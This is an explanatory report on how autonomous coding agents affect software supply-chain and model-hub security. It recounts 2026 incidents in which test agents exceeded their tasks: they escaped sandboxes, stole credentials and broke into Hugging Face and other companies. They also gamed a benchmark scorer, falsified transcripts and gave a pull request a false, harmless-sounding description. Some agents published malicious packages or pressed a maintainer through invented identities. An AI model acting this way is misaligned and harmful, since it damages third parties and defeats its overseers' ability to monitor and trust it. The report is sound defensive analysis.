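# Autonomous AI agents and the security of software supply chains and open model hubs

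## Packages, model hubs and the agents that use them

Most programs include code that their developers did not write. A developer whose program needs to read PDF files or resize images usually installs a package, a bundle of ready-made code that somebody else publishes and maintains. That package often needs other packages, called its dependencies, to run. A program's software supply chain consists of all this outside code and the tools and services that build and deliver the program. An attacker who adds malicious code to one widely used package can reach everyone who depends on it without attacking them directly.

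AI agents now do a good part of this work. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can run commands and change files as well as write text. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of coding agents and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted one by 21 February 2026. The share is far higher among younger projects. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) examined 12,794 projects that began after late August 2025 and found signs of an agent in about 72% to 76% by early April 2026. These figures count a project with one stray configuration file the same as one where agents write most of the code. Still, in 41% of the new projects that kept agent files, more than a fifth of the commits (saved changes to the code) showed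 signs of AI assistance.

### One job from request to release

Suppose a developer maintains a note-taking program, written in Python, that anyone can install for free. She asks an agent on her laptop to add a search that finds notes by meaning instead of exact words, and to publish a new version once the search works.

The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. Robbes and colleagues describe a loop in which the harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model returns a response that may include a request to use one. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model signals that it has finished. Before running a tool, the harness can pause for the developer's permission, but some users set it to approve everything automatically.

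At the start of the job, the code that runs comes from the maker of the harness. It runs under the developer's user account, with access to her files and credentials (the tokens, keys and passwords that let their holder act on a service). She may also have added other people's code, such as tool servers and skills. A tool server is a program that offers the agent extra tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. A tool server for her issue tracker would hold a credential for the tracker. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. If the harness, a tool server or a skill were hostile, she could lose whatever her account can reach before the agent had installed any packages.

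The agent begins by reading the project. This runs no new outside code, but it matters because the agent acts on what it reads. Many projects now include instructions for agents, in files with names such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found such files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects on 16 October 2026, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Those instructions are legitimate, but a stranger can also put text where an agent will read it, in a web page, a bug report or a proposed change to the documentation, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The stranger doesn't need the developer's credentials, because the agent already has them.

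The new search requires a package that compares texts, so the agent looks on a registry, a public service from which developers install packages by name. Python's registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Anyone can publish on PyPI under an unused name, so a plausible name is weak evidence that a package is what it appears to be. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) gives a harmless example in which developers who mean to install scikit-learn instead download sklearn, a deprecated placeholder package, about 1.7 million times a month.

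The agent then runs the install command, and code written by strangers starts to run on the laptop. The command also installs the package's dependencies, and their dependencies in turn. Zimmermann and colleagues, cited by Bagmar and Saraf, found that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers. Any of these packages may contain an install script, which runs automatically during installation, for instance to compile a component for that machine. The documentation of pip, Python's standard installer, warns in *Secure installs* that by default an installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions".

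For years, JavaScript packages could also run code during installation. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm's installer has ignored dependencies' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them, according to *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) from GitHub, which runs npm. A hostile package can still run its code when the program first uses it. The list of approved scripts is stored in the project's package.json file, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), so an agent that can edit the project can usually edit the list too.

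All of this code runs with the developer's permissions. Bagmar and Saraf describe how attackers published a package under the name of an internal dependency of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The ordinary install command was enough to send users' login keys and environment variables to the attackers. A hostile package therefore harms first the people who install it, and then the owners of every service that their keys give access to.

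The search also needs a model that turns each note into a list of numbers, so that the program can compare notes by meaning. The agent gets this model from a model hub, a platform where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, held around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026).

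Loading a trained model can involve running code as well as reading data. The model is mostly a very large set of numbers, its weights, which are useless without a description of the calculation that uses them. For a standard design, a configuration file is enough. A model with a new kind of layer, or an unusual way of preparing its input, has to come with Python code that defines the calculation; otherwise, as Siddiq and colleagues point out, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. They analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code from five hubs. If the user sets an option to trust the repository, the loading library downloads this code and runs it with the same rights as any other program on the machine. Some weight files can also contain instructions, because the pickle format, PyTorch's default according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, stores a list of steps that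 the computer carries out on loading.

Datasets may also include code, which fetches, unpacks or reshapes the data before use. The hub itself may run that code. SC Media reported that in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the attacker used a malicious dataset to get into the company's data-processing pipeline. In the note-taking job, hostile model code would harm the developer and later her users, whose copies of the program will load the same model.

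When the agent runs the tests, the developer's program, the new packages and the model's code all run together. A common precaution is to put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep running code away from other systems. *YUL* (2026), a proposal for stopping agents from installing outdated packages, also describes this precaution. The sandbox limits the harm to what is inside it and what it can reach. This job needs the registry and the hub, so code in the sandbox must be able to reach some network destinations, directly or through another service. Each permitted destination is also a possible way out for stolen data.

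Once the tests pass, the agent pushes (uploads) the change to the shared copy of the code on GitHub, using the developer's credential and often her name. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) identified 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a snapshot from October 2025. A search for the agent's own account would have found only 3.3% of them. Other agents left almost no distinguishing mark on their changes. A hostile change at this stage reaches the project's other contributors, who will run it on their own machines.

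The push starts the build and release pipeline (CI/CD), automated jobs that test, build and publish the program. These jobs typically install the dependencies afresh, so a hostile package runs a second time, possibly on a machine that holds the credential for publishing new versions to PyPI. Anyone who obtains that credential can send code to every user of the note-taking program. GitHub describes this as the recurring pattern of the past year's attacks, in which an attacker compromises one project, collects the credentials within reach, and uses them to publish malware through other projects, where the search for credentials begins again.

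Until the end of July 2026, an attacker with a single leaked npm token that bypassed two-factor login could take over the account, create more tokens and add a maintainer, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Newer arrangements replace the stored token with a short-lived credential for one named pipeline (trusted publishing) and attach to the package a signed statement of its source and build process (a provenance attestation).

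### What changes when an agent does the job

Every weakness in that job existed before agents did. A person doing the work by hand also installs code written by strangers, and may well keep a publishing token on the same laptop.

The most obvious difference is that nobody checks the install command before an agent runs it. Bagmar and Saraf argue that a short moment of review, in which a developer might notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address, had limited the harm from old installation habits. To test agents without that review, they put twelve kinds of unsafe set-up instruction into ordinary-looking Python projects and had nine combinations of harness and model set the projects up. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings but missed untrusted sources almost everywhere. None of the four harnesses automatically checked a package's name, source or version, and the same model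 could catch an attack in one harness and install it in another.

These runs tested agents, so they don't show how many of the traps a hurried person would have spotted. Such a person would probably have missed some, since Bagmar and Saraf cite earlier research in which developers judged packages by reputation and did not review the code. Automatic approval removes even the weak check that the pause provided.

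*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports a preliminary study of proposed code changes in which agents chose dependency versions with already known vulnerabilities more often than human developers did. Agents picked such a version in 2.46% of the cases where they added or updated a dependency.

Text from strangers also influences an agent more than it does a person. A person reading a project's documentation can usually tell the project's advice from her employer's orders, but a model receives both in one sequence of text, to which the harness keeps adding file contents, web pages and error messages. Training a model to refuse harmful requests only partly helps. Qu and colleagues, cited by Bagmar and Saraf, found that openly malicious instructions never succeeded against strongly defended coding agents, while the same payload hidden in documentation that the agents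 reused succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time.

The agent's access while it reads also matters. In the running example, one process can open the developer's files, download from the hub, push to GitHub and start a release. The developer has the same credentials, but she is unlikely to follow a stranger's instructions with all of them available. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that someone could read, change or publish by misusing an agent or a credential. Here the blast radius includes every user of the program, although no step before publication requires access to those users.

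The speed and number of agents matter because defenders need time to notice a bad release. According to GitHub, since July 2026 its dependency update tool, Dependabot, has waited until a release has been public for at least three days before proposing an ordinary update, a delay known as a cooldown. Security fixes still go out immediately. An agent without a cooldown may install a malicious release minutes after it appears, and a company running a hundred copies of that agent with the same settings may repeat the mistake a hundred times within hours.

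It is hard to know how many packages agents install. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) cites measurements by the security company Bloom Security of about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's. Bloom stands to benefit from large numbers, so these figures are best read as rough.

Finally, an agent keeps trying when a command fails. The harness feeds the error back to the model, and the model proposes something else. This is how an agent repairs a failing test, and the loop works the same way when the error comes from a security control. If the sandbox refuses a download, the agent may try another server, another tool or another credential on the machine without being told to. Written rules are a poor defence against this because they can't block an action. Zarzycki found at least one prohibition in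 77.8% of the projects' instruction sets, but the harness, the sandbox or the service at the other end has to enforce it. SC Media reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents in the July intrusion, across what the company called "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes".

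## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises to solve on isolated machines. The agents broke in to try to cheat on the exercises, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

Three parties have since published accounts of what happened. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and published a detailed timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report in August. The third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. It draws on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts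 of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the extent of the break-in, so the figures for damage come only from the two companies.

### The test and its package proxy

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness and requires a working attack that exploits it. To prove the attack worked, the agent submits a "flag", a piece of data it should be able to read only after breaking in. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, ExploitGym's maintainers are outside OpenAI and had no part in running this test.

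To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking work in its public products and let some agents reason for far longer than a customer's agent can. Two models took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the activity came from an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and for working with other agents, and never meant to release it. The rest of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

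Each agent worked in its own isolated container without a direct connection to the internet. Because many tasks require extra software, OpenAI had set up a package proxy, an internal server that fetches packages from public registries and keeps copies for later requests. The proxy, JFrog's Artifactory, could reach the internet, and all the agents shared it. Wijk and colleagues understand that JFrog never designed it to stop users from communicating through it.

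Agents had discovered both facts well before July. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on the proxy, asking for files that their tasks needed, and by 26 May some had used the proxy to reach the internet. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the proxy. After an outage and an alert, OpenAI rebuilt the server on 5 and 6 July, fixed the weakness that had allowed the takeover, and let the tests resume on 7 July.

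### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

The repair held for about a day. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents again reached a public web page through the proxy. The weakness was a server-side request forgery, in which a server fetches an address for someone who could not reach it directly. It was one of several vulnerabilities the agents found in the product. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) counted eight credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes.

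The message board reappeared the same day. Its main version began at about 23:00 UTC, when an agent that had concluded that its task was impossible left a request for help in the proxy's stored files. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and most of the others apparently never came across the board.

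On 9 July the agents gained two footholds outside OpenAI. One was a web application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running for CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. The application required no login, and the agents took control of the customer's container, which gave them a machine with full internet access. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not breached. For the second, the agents used a leaked credential to enter a user's account at a hosting service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", and stored files there.

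The agents were interested in Hugging Face because they guessed that it held datasets, solutions or records of earlier test runs that would help them with their tasks. On 10 July one agent found 14 access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users, which somebody had left in a public dataset on the hub. The agent checked that the accounts could write to the platform and posted the tokens on the board. Wijk and colleagues describe the same discovery as two working credentials, and neither source explains the difference. For the rest of the day the agents mostly tried ordinary routes. They tried to open accounts and asked for access to restricted datasets, and a few of these requests succeeded.

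Early on 11 July the same agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers. When someone uploads a dataset, worker programs on those servers open it so the website can preview its rows. The agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a file-disclosure weakness, and at 04:38 UTC a worker returned some of its configuration, including credentials for the production systems. Those credentials were on the message board within half an hour.

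At 16:07 UTC an agent ran its first command on a worker, this time through template injection, a weakness in which software treats supplied text as code. Hugging Face's first announcement had described both routes as ways of running code. According to the security company Elastic, the later timeline corrected this, because the first route only disclosed files. The difference is important for anyone who runs a hub, since a rule against executing uploaded code would have stopped the second route but not the first, which needed only a data file that the worker trusted too much.

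### Inside Hugging Face

OpenAI found that in under 13 hours the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services. They ran code on 41 production workers in all and gained full control of at least one of the machines those workers ran on.

Each step depended on a credential found in the one before. A worker held temporary credentials for the machine it ran on, which the agents used to read the secrets stored in the cluster. These included keys to the company's private network, code repositories and internal messaging system, and to several cloud providers. The private network key let the agents past the network restrictions around the source code, and they downloaded four private repositories. They also copied rows from private datasets and a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's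 account. One agent encrypted a private benchmark archive they had taken, divided it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on the hub.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dated between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The attackers spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure, according to the timeline skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The Italian site noze gives daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, so the true total is probably higher.

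The drop after 11 July came mostly from a large share of the agents stopping at the same moment, at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, rather than from anyone's defences. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI took another week to realise that the agents were its own. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

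### Why the agents attacked

Some ExploitGym tasks have no solution. The weakness named in a task may be real but useless to an attacker, and the benchmark's creators could not always tell. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

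That is strong evidence that agents turned to the board because they were stuck, but it doesn't show how many tasks are impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. The two figures probably measure different things, since an agent can reach a correct answer by a route the task forbids.

Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could cheat on any task by computing its flag instead of attacking anything. But the instructions allowed them to exploit only the named weakness, and the agents had read the paper that describes the benchmark. They concluded that an automated scorer would check each transcript and fail any agent that had obtained the flag another way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so according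 to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the computed flags.

Instead they spent days looking for a way to fool a scorer that wasn't there. Some tried to replace their target program with an easier one, and others tried to alter their transcripts or tamper with the scoring itself. They needed to know how the scorer worked to do any of this well, and they hoped to learn that from records of other ExploitGym runs, which they expected to find at Hugging Face.

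The three accounts disagree somewhat about what the agents wanted. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were after the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI also describes agents looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning about the scorer mattered more, because many agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution to steal. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation lists the search for solutions among the less common reasons, along with wanting credentials and shared infrastructure. The investigators had better evidence, since they could search the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did. The agents would have gone after the same private files in either case.

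OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. It reviewed the research model's training runs and found that both cheating and the probing of surrounding systems became more common as training went on. In one example, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to improvised channels. The investigators' remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's own account.

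OpenAI's own chronology casts some doubt on its description of the incident as "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents to coincide. The first agents to leave notes on the proxy in May were working on unrelated tasks, one of which involved a protein database. They had also been given work they could not finish with the tools allowed, and had looked for a way around the restrictions.

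The missing safeguards also contributed to the intrusion. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents attacked surrounding infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the harness and standing instructions of its public products. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and assessing the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the investigators' remit. However, the investigators think the filters OpenAI had switched off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

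### How hundreds of agents worked together

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though almost none had planned to. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. They found that over 90% joined quickly once another agent confirmed the file-disclosure weakness. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the board's research would benefit everyone, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

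The agents organised their work to a surprising degree. One agent, which had inherited its notes from the founder of the board, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Others specialised in one part of the attack, or acted as coordinators and told newcomers what to do. The agents agreed on ways to claim shared resources and veto each other's plans. After one agent mistakenly impersonated another on 13 July, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. None of this worked reliably. In one case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, received none and went ahead.

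Some agents risked their own chances of success to help the group. They set small traps on their machines to find out what the scorer did and send that information to the board after the agents had submitted their answers and shut down. A faulty trap could spoil the submission, and the agent that set it would never see the result. One agent reasoned that such diagnostics were "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add."

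The most worrying finding for defenders is that agents developed a way to make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain examples. All the examples investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer. But a transcript is weaker evidence of what an agent did if the agent can alter it, whatever its reason.

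The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They report that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This should have little effect on the counts of agents and messages, which the investigators could check against the board, but their descriptions of individual agents' motives are less certain.

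### Two near misses in the supply chain

The agents never delivered hostile code to Hugging Face's users or OpenAI's customers, but they twice got partway along a route that attackers use to do so.

The first case began inside OpenAI on 9 July. ExploitGym's target programs start from container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. OpenAI's machines fetched these images through the same proxy as the agents' packages. An agent used a cache-poisoning weakness to store its own image under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any machine that later requested the trusted image through the proxy could have received the agent's version and run it automatically. The agent was trying to get its own target machine to run the image, which would have given it control of that machine from the inside.

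OpenAI confirmed that the replacement succeeded but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the false image. The attack still needed a target to start or restart, because a target would request a new copy only then. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered and tried to crash their own targets so that a modified version might load instead, risking permanent failure at their tasks. The investigators never saw these attempts succeed.

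So luck played a large part. OpenAI mentions no check that would have rejected the false image, and it accepts that a restarted target could have run it. The finding that nothing ran the image also depends on records from systems that agents had broken into. By 19 July agents again had administrator rights on the proxy and could fairly easily have edited what it stored. The investigators thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the message board's record, but they could not rule it out.

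A related attack did succeed against the proxy, which OpenAI had put between its agents and the public registries as a precaution. On 13 July agents placed a hostile package in the account they were using at Organization 1 and had the proxy fetch it. The weakness this time was unsafe deserialisation, in which software turns stored data back into working objects before checking that they are safe. Processing the package was enough to make the proxy run the agents' code, and the agents stole the key the proxy uses to sign administrator credentials.

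The consequences lasted beyond these runs. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found the stolen key material, and code for using it, among the proxy's stored files. They used these to regain administrator access, then took credentials for the automated pipeline of OpenAI's research environment and read 956 secrets from a cloud service for storing secrets.

The second near miss took place at Hugging Face on 13 July. An agent used a stolen key to change the code in a private repository and open a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version. Somebody closed the request and deleted the branch before the change was merged or released. OpenAI does not say who did this, or whether a reviewer had noticed anything wrong.

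By then the agent's code had already run, because opening the request started the repository's automated tests, which executed it. The code sent a signal over the network to show that it had worked. Review before merging protects the released program but not the machines that test a proposal before anybody has read it, and those machines may hold their own credentials.

The agent had also given its change a false description that made it sound harmless. Greenblatt calls this representative of the most severe attempts to deceive humans that the investigators found. The AI that first analysed the transcript did not clearly describe the behaviour as malicious. When the investigators asked for a second review, another AI suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change. An automated reviewer can evidently miss a problem with a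 proposal even when it can read the proposer's reasoning.

### What stayed intact, and what remains unknown

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the last recorded action, states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small web applications that users run on the hub). It also states that the company checked its container images and published packages, which other companies install, and found them clean. The second statement is stronger because it describes a completed check.

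The first needs some qualification, because the agents did write to the public part of the hub. They uploaded malicious datasets, used a public dataset to pass commands to the workers they controlled, and published stolen data in others. Hugging Face's statement is compatible with this if the agents used only repositories they had created. However, OpenAI writes that one agent "repurposed" a public dataset repository and does not say whose it was.

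It is also unclear how much credit Hugging Face's defences deserve for the result. The agents had tokens that could write to the accounts of 14 users, so from 10 July onwards they may well have been able to alter those users' models without breaking into any server. Nothing in the three accounts of the intrusion suggests that they tried, and altering models would not have helped them learn about the scorer. An attacker who instead wanted to reach the hub's users would have had much the same access at that stage.

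Hugging Face's 16 July account of what the agents took listed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners or customers. OpenAI's later, longer list includes the four code repositories, database credentials, dozens of keys to other companies' services, and files from at least one user's private account. OpenAI does not say how many users had private data copied by the agents.

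Other gaps are deliberate. OpenAI has not named Organization 1, and it removed details of the research model's training and the agents' budgets from the investigators' report to protect its intellectual property. The investigators were not asked whether agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. Their remit ended on 13 July, so they also did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The public account of that compromise comes from OpenAI, although the company says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

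## Kinds of incident, and how strong the evidence is

Hugging Face could not tell at first whose agents had broken into its systems in July 2026, since a criminal's agents could have left much the same traces as OpenAI's test agents. The difference matters a lot for prevention, because a tighter sandbox at OpenAI would have contained its test agents but would not have stopped a criminal's. Asking whether a person intended harm and what part the agent played sorts most incidents well enough to show which defence should come first.

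| Kind of incident | Did a person intend harm? | The agent's part | First defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeds its task | No | It attacks or damages something outside its job | A sandbox with narrow outbound access, and credentials that cover only the task |
| An attacker directs an agent | Yes | It does the attacker's work, such as writing malware or breaking in | Checks on incoming packages and code changes, fast patching, fast detection |
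| An attacker deceives an agent | Yes | It works for its owner but follows a stranger's planted instructions | Keeping powerful credentials away from any agent that reads strangers' text |
| Malware goes after an agent's tools or credentials | Yes | It holds what the attacker wants | Fewer and shorter-lived credentials, and vetting of skills and tool servers |

OpenAI distinguishes two routes to harm by intent in its planning for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. One is malicious people using the model, and the other is unauthorised actions by the model itself.

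The defences depend on who controls the agent. An organisation can confine its own agents but not an attacker's, so it has to check what comes in and quickly detect what gets through. A deceived agent belongs to the organisation but follows instructions in a stranger's text (prompt injection), so it is safer to limit what the agent can do after reading such text. The Cline case (see "Protecting the build and release pipeline") involved this kind of deception, while the SANDWORM_MODE malware (see "Checking the skills, tool servers and editor extensions an agent loads") targeted agents' tools.

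The same event can also be a different kind of incident for different parties. In one of the cases below, an agent in a test published a malicious package. For the operator, the problem was that the agent had exceeded its task, but the companies that installed the package were dealing with an ordinary malicious package and needed the same checks they would use against any criminal.

### Agents that exceeded their tasks

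The Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look. But the machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the exercises. Anthropic had also not applied the monitoring and classifiers (filters that block dangerous activity) that protect its public models, although the models kept their safety training.

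The most damaging case involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and in four runs the model had trouble reaching it and attacked the real company instead. The model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it acknowledged at some point in its written reasoning that the company was real, but continued anyway.

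Claude Mythos 5 attacked through the software supply chain. In the exercise, it found set-up instructions for new developers that included installing a package that didn't exist on PyPI, so it published a malicious package under that name. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The malicious code stole the scanner's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

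In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected the July account. It added a fourth incident that the July search had missed, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. A much wider search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as severe. Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records from its victim's systems.

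Anthropic's larger correction was about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September it conceded that it should not have relied on the model's own statements. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from midway points in the incident and given it clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now attributes the problem to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model may also have stopped by luck, since it kept attacking in most of the restarts.

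The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so no sandbox failed. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers, for the same reason as OpenAI did in its July tests.

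Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions where it expected other people's coding agents to read them. An agent left public notes that later agents in the test found and used. Nobody was watching the runs themselves, and AISI's general network monitoring did not flag suspicious traffic until 28 July, three days after the activity began.

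The instructions partly explain this behaviour. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack but did not specify what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made it look as if the agents could not complete the exercise without breaking the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution.

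AISI then built a simulation to measure how often models would attempt this kind of supply-chain attack. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of invented hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Most runs began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the classifiers were again off. Another AI model simulated every machine, website and maintainer, so nothing real was at risk.

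GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did so, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. These rates might have been higher with more time, since some runs used up their budget earlier in the attack.

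Souly and colleagues tested Astra on the ten scenarios that had most often led it to attack in early tests. With the standard instructions, 26 of 50 runs reached the last stage of the attack. When they added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. A clear statement of scope is therefore well worth including for anyone who runs agents, though 8% of runs still reached the last stage with one.

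Astra requested approval for a specific action in 82% of those runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the harness sent its usual automatic reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs the model treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. An unattended harness would be safer if its default reply refused permission.

Astra often detected flaws in the simulation and sometimes gave them as its reason for going ahead. Souly and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra comes from this. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the independent findings out of its launch announcement, though they appear in the model's system card. OpenAI reports, however, that in its own tests of realistic browsing and office work,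 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. Both results may well be right, since a model can behave better at office work and worse in a hacking exercise where everything else has failed. Neither set of tests shows how Astra behaves when it gets stuck on an ordinary coding job.

There is much less evidence about other companies' agents. Souly and colleagues cite an August 2026 Reuters story relaying The Information's report that a Meta model hacked another company during testing. For Google, the evidence is a total that covers several companies. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all given METR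 their most capable internal models to study. The incidents include faked results and attempts to cover tracks as well as sandbox escapes, so not all of them were break-ins. The Decoder doesn't break the total down by company, so the figure can't support a claim about Google's agents in particular.

More cases involving OpenAI became public in September. Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, Help Net Security reported. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Hugging Face intrusion, *Incident 1604*, links to another September case, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts 53 times.

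### Attacks with a person behind them

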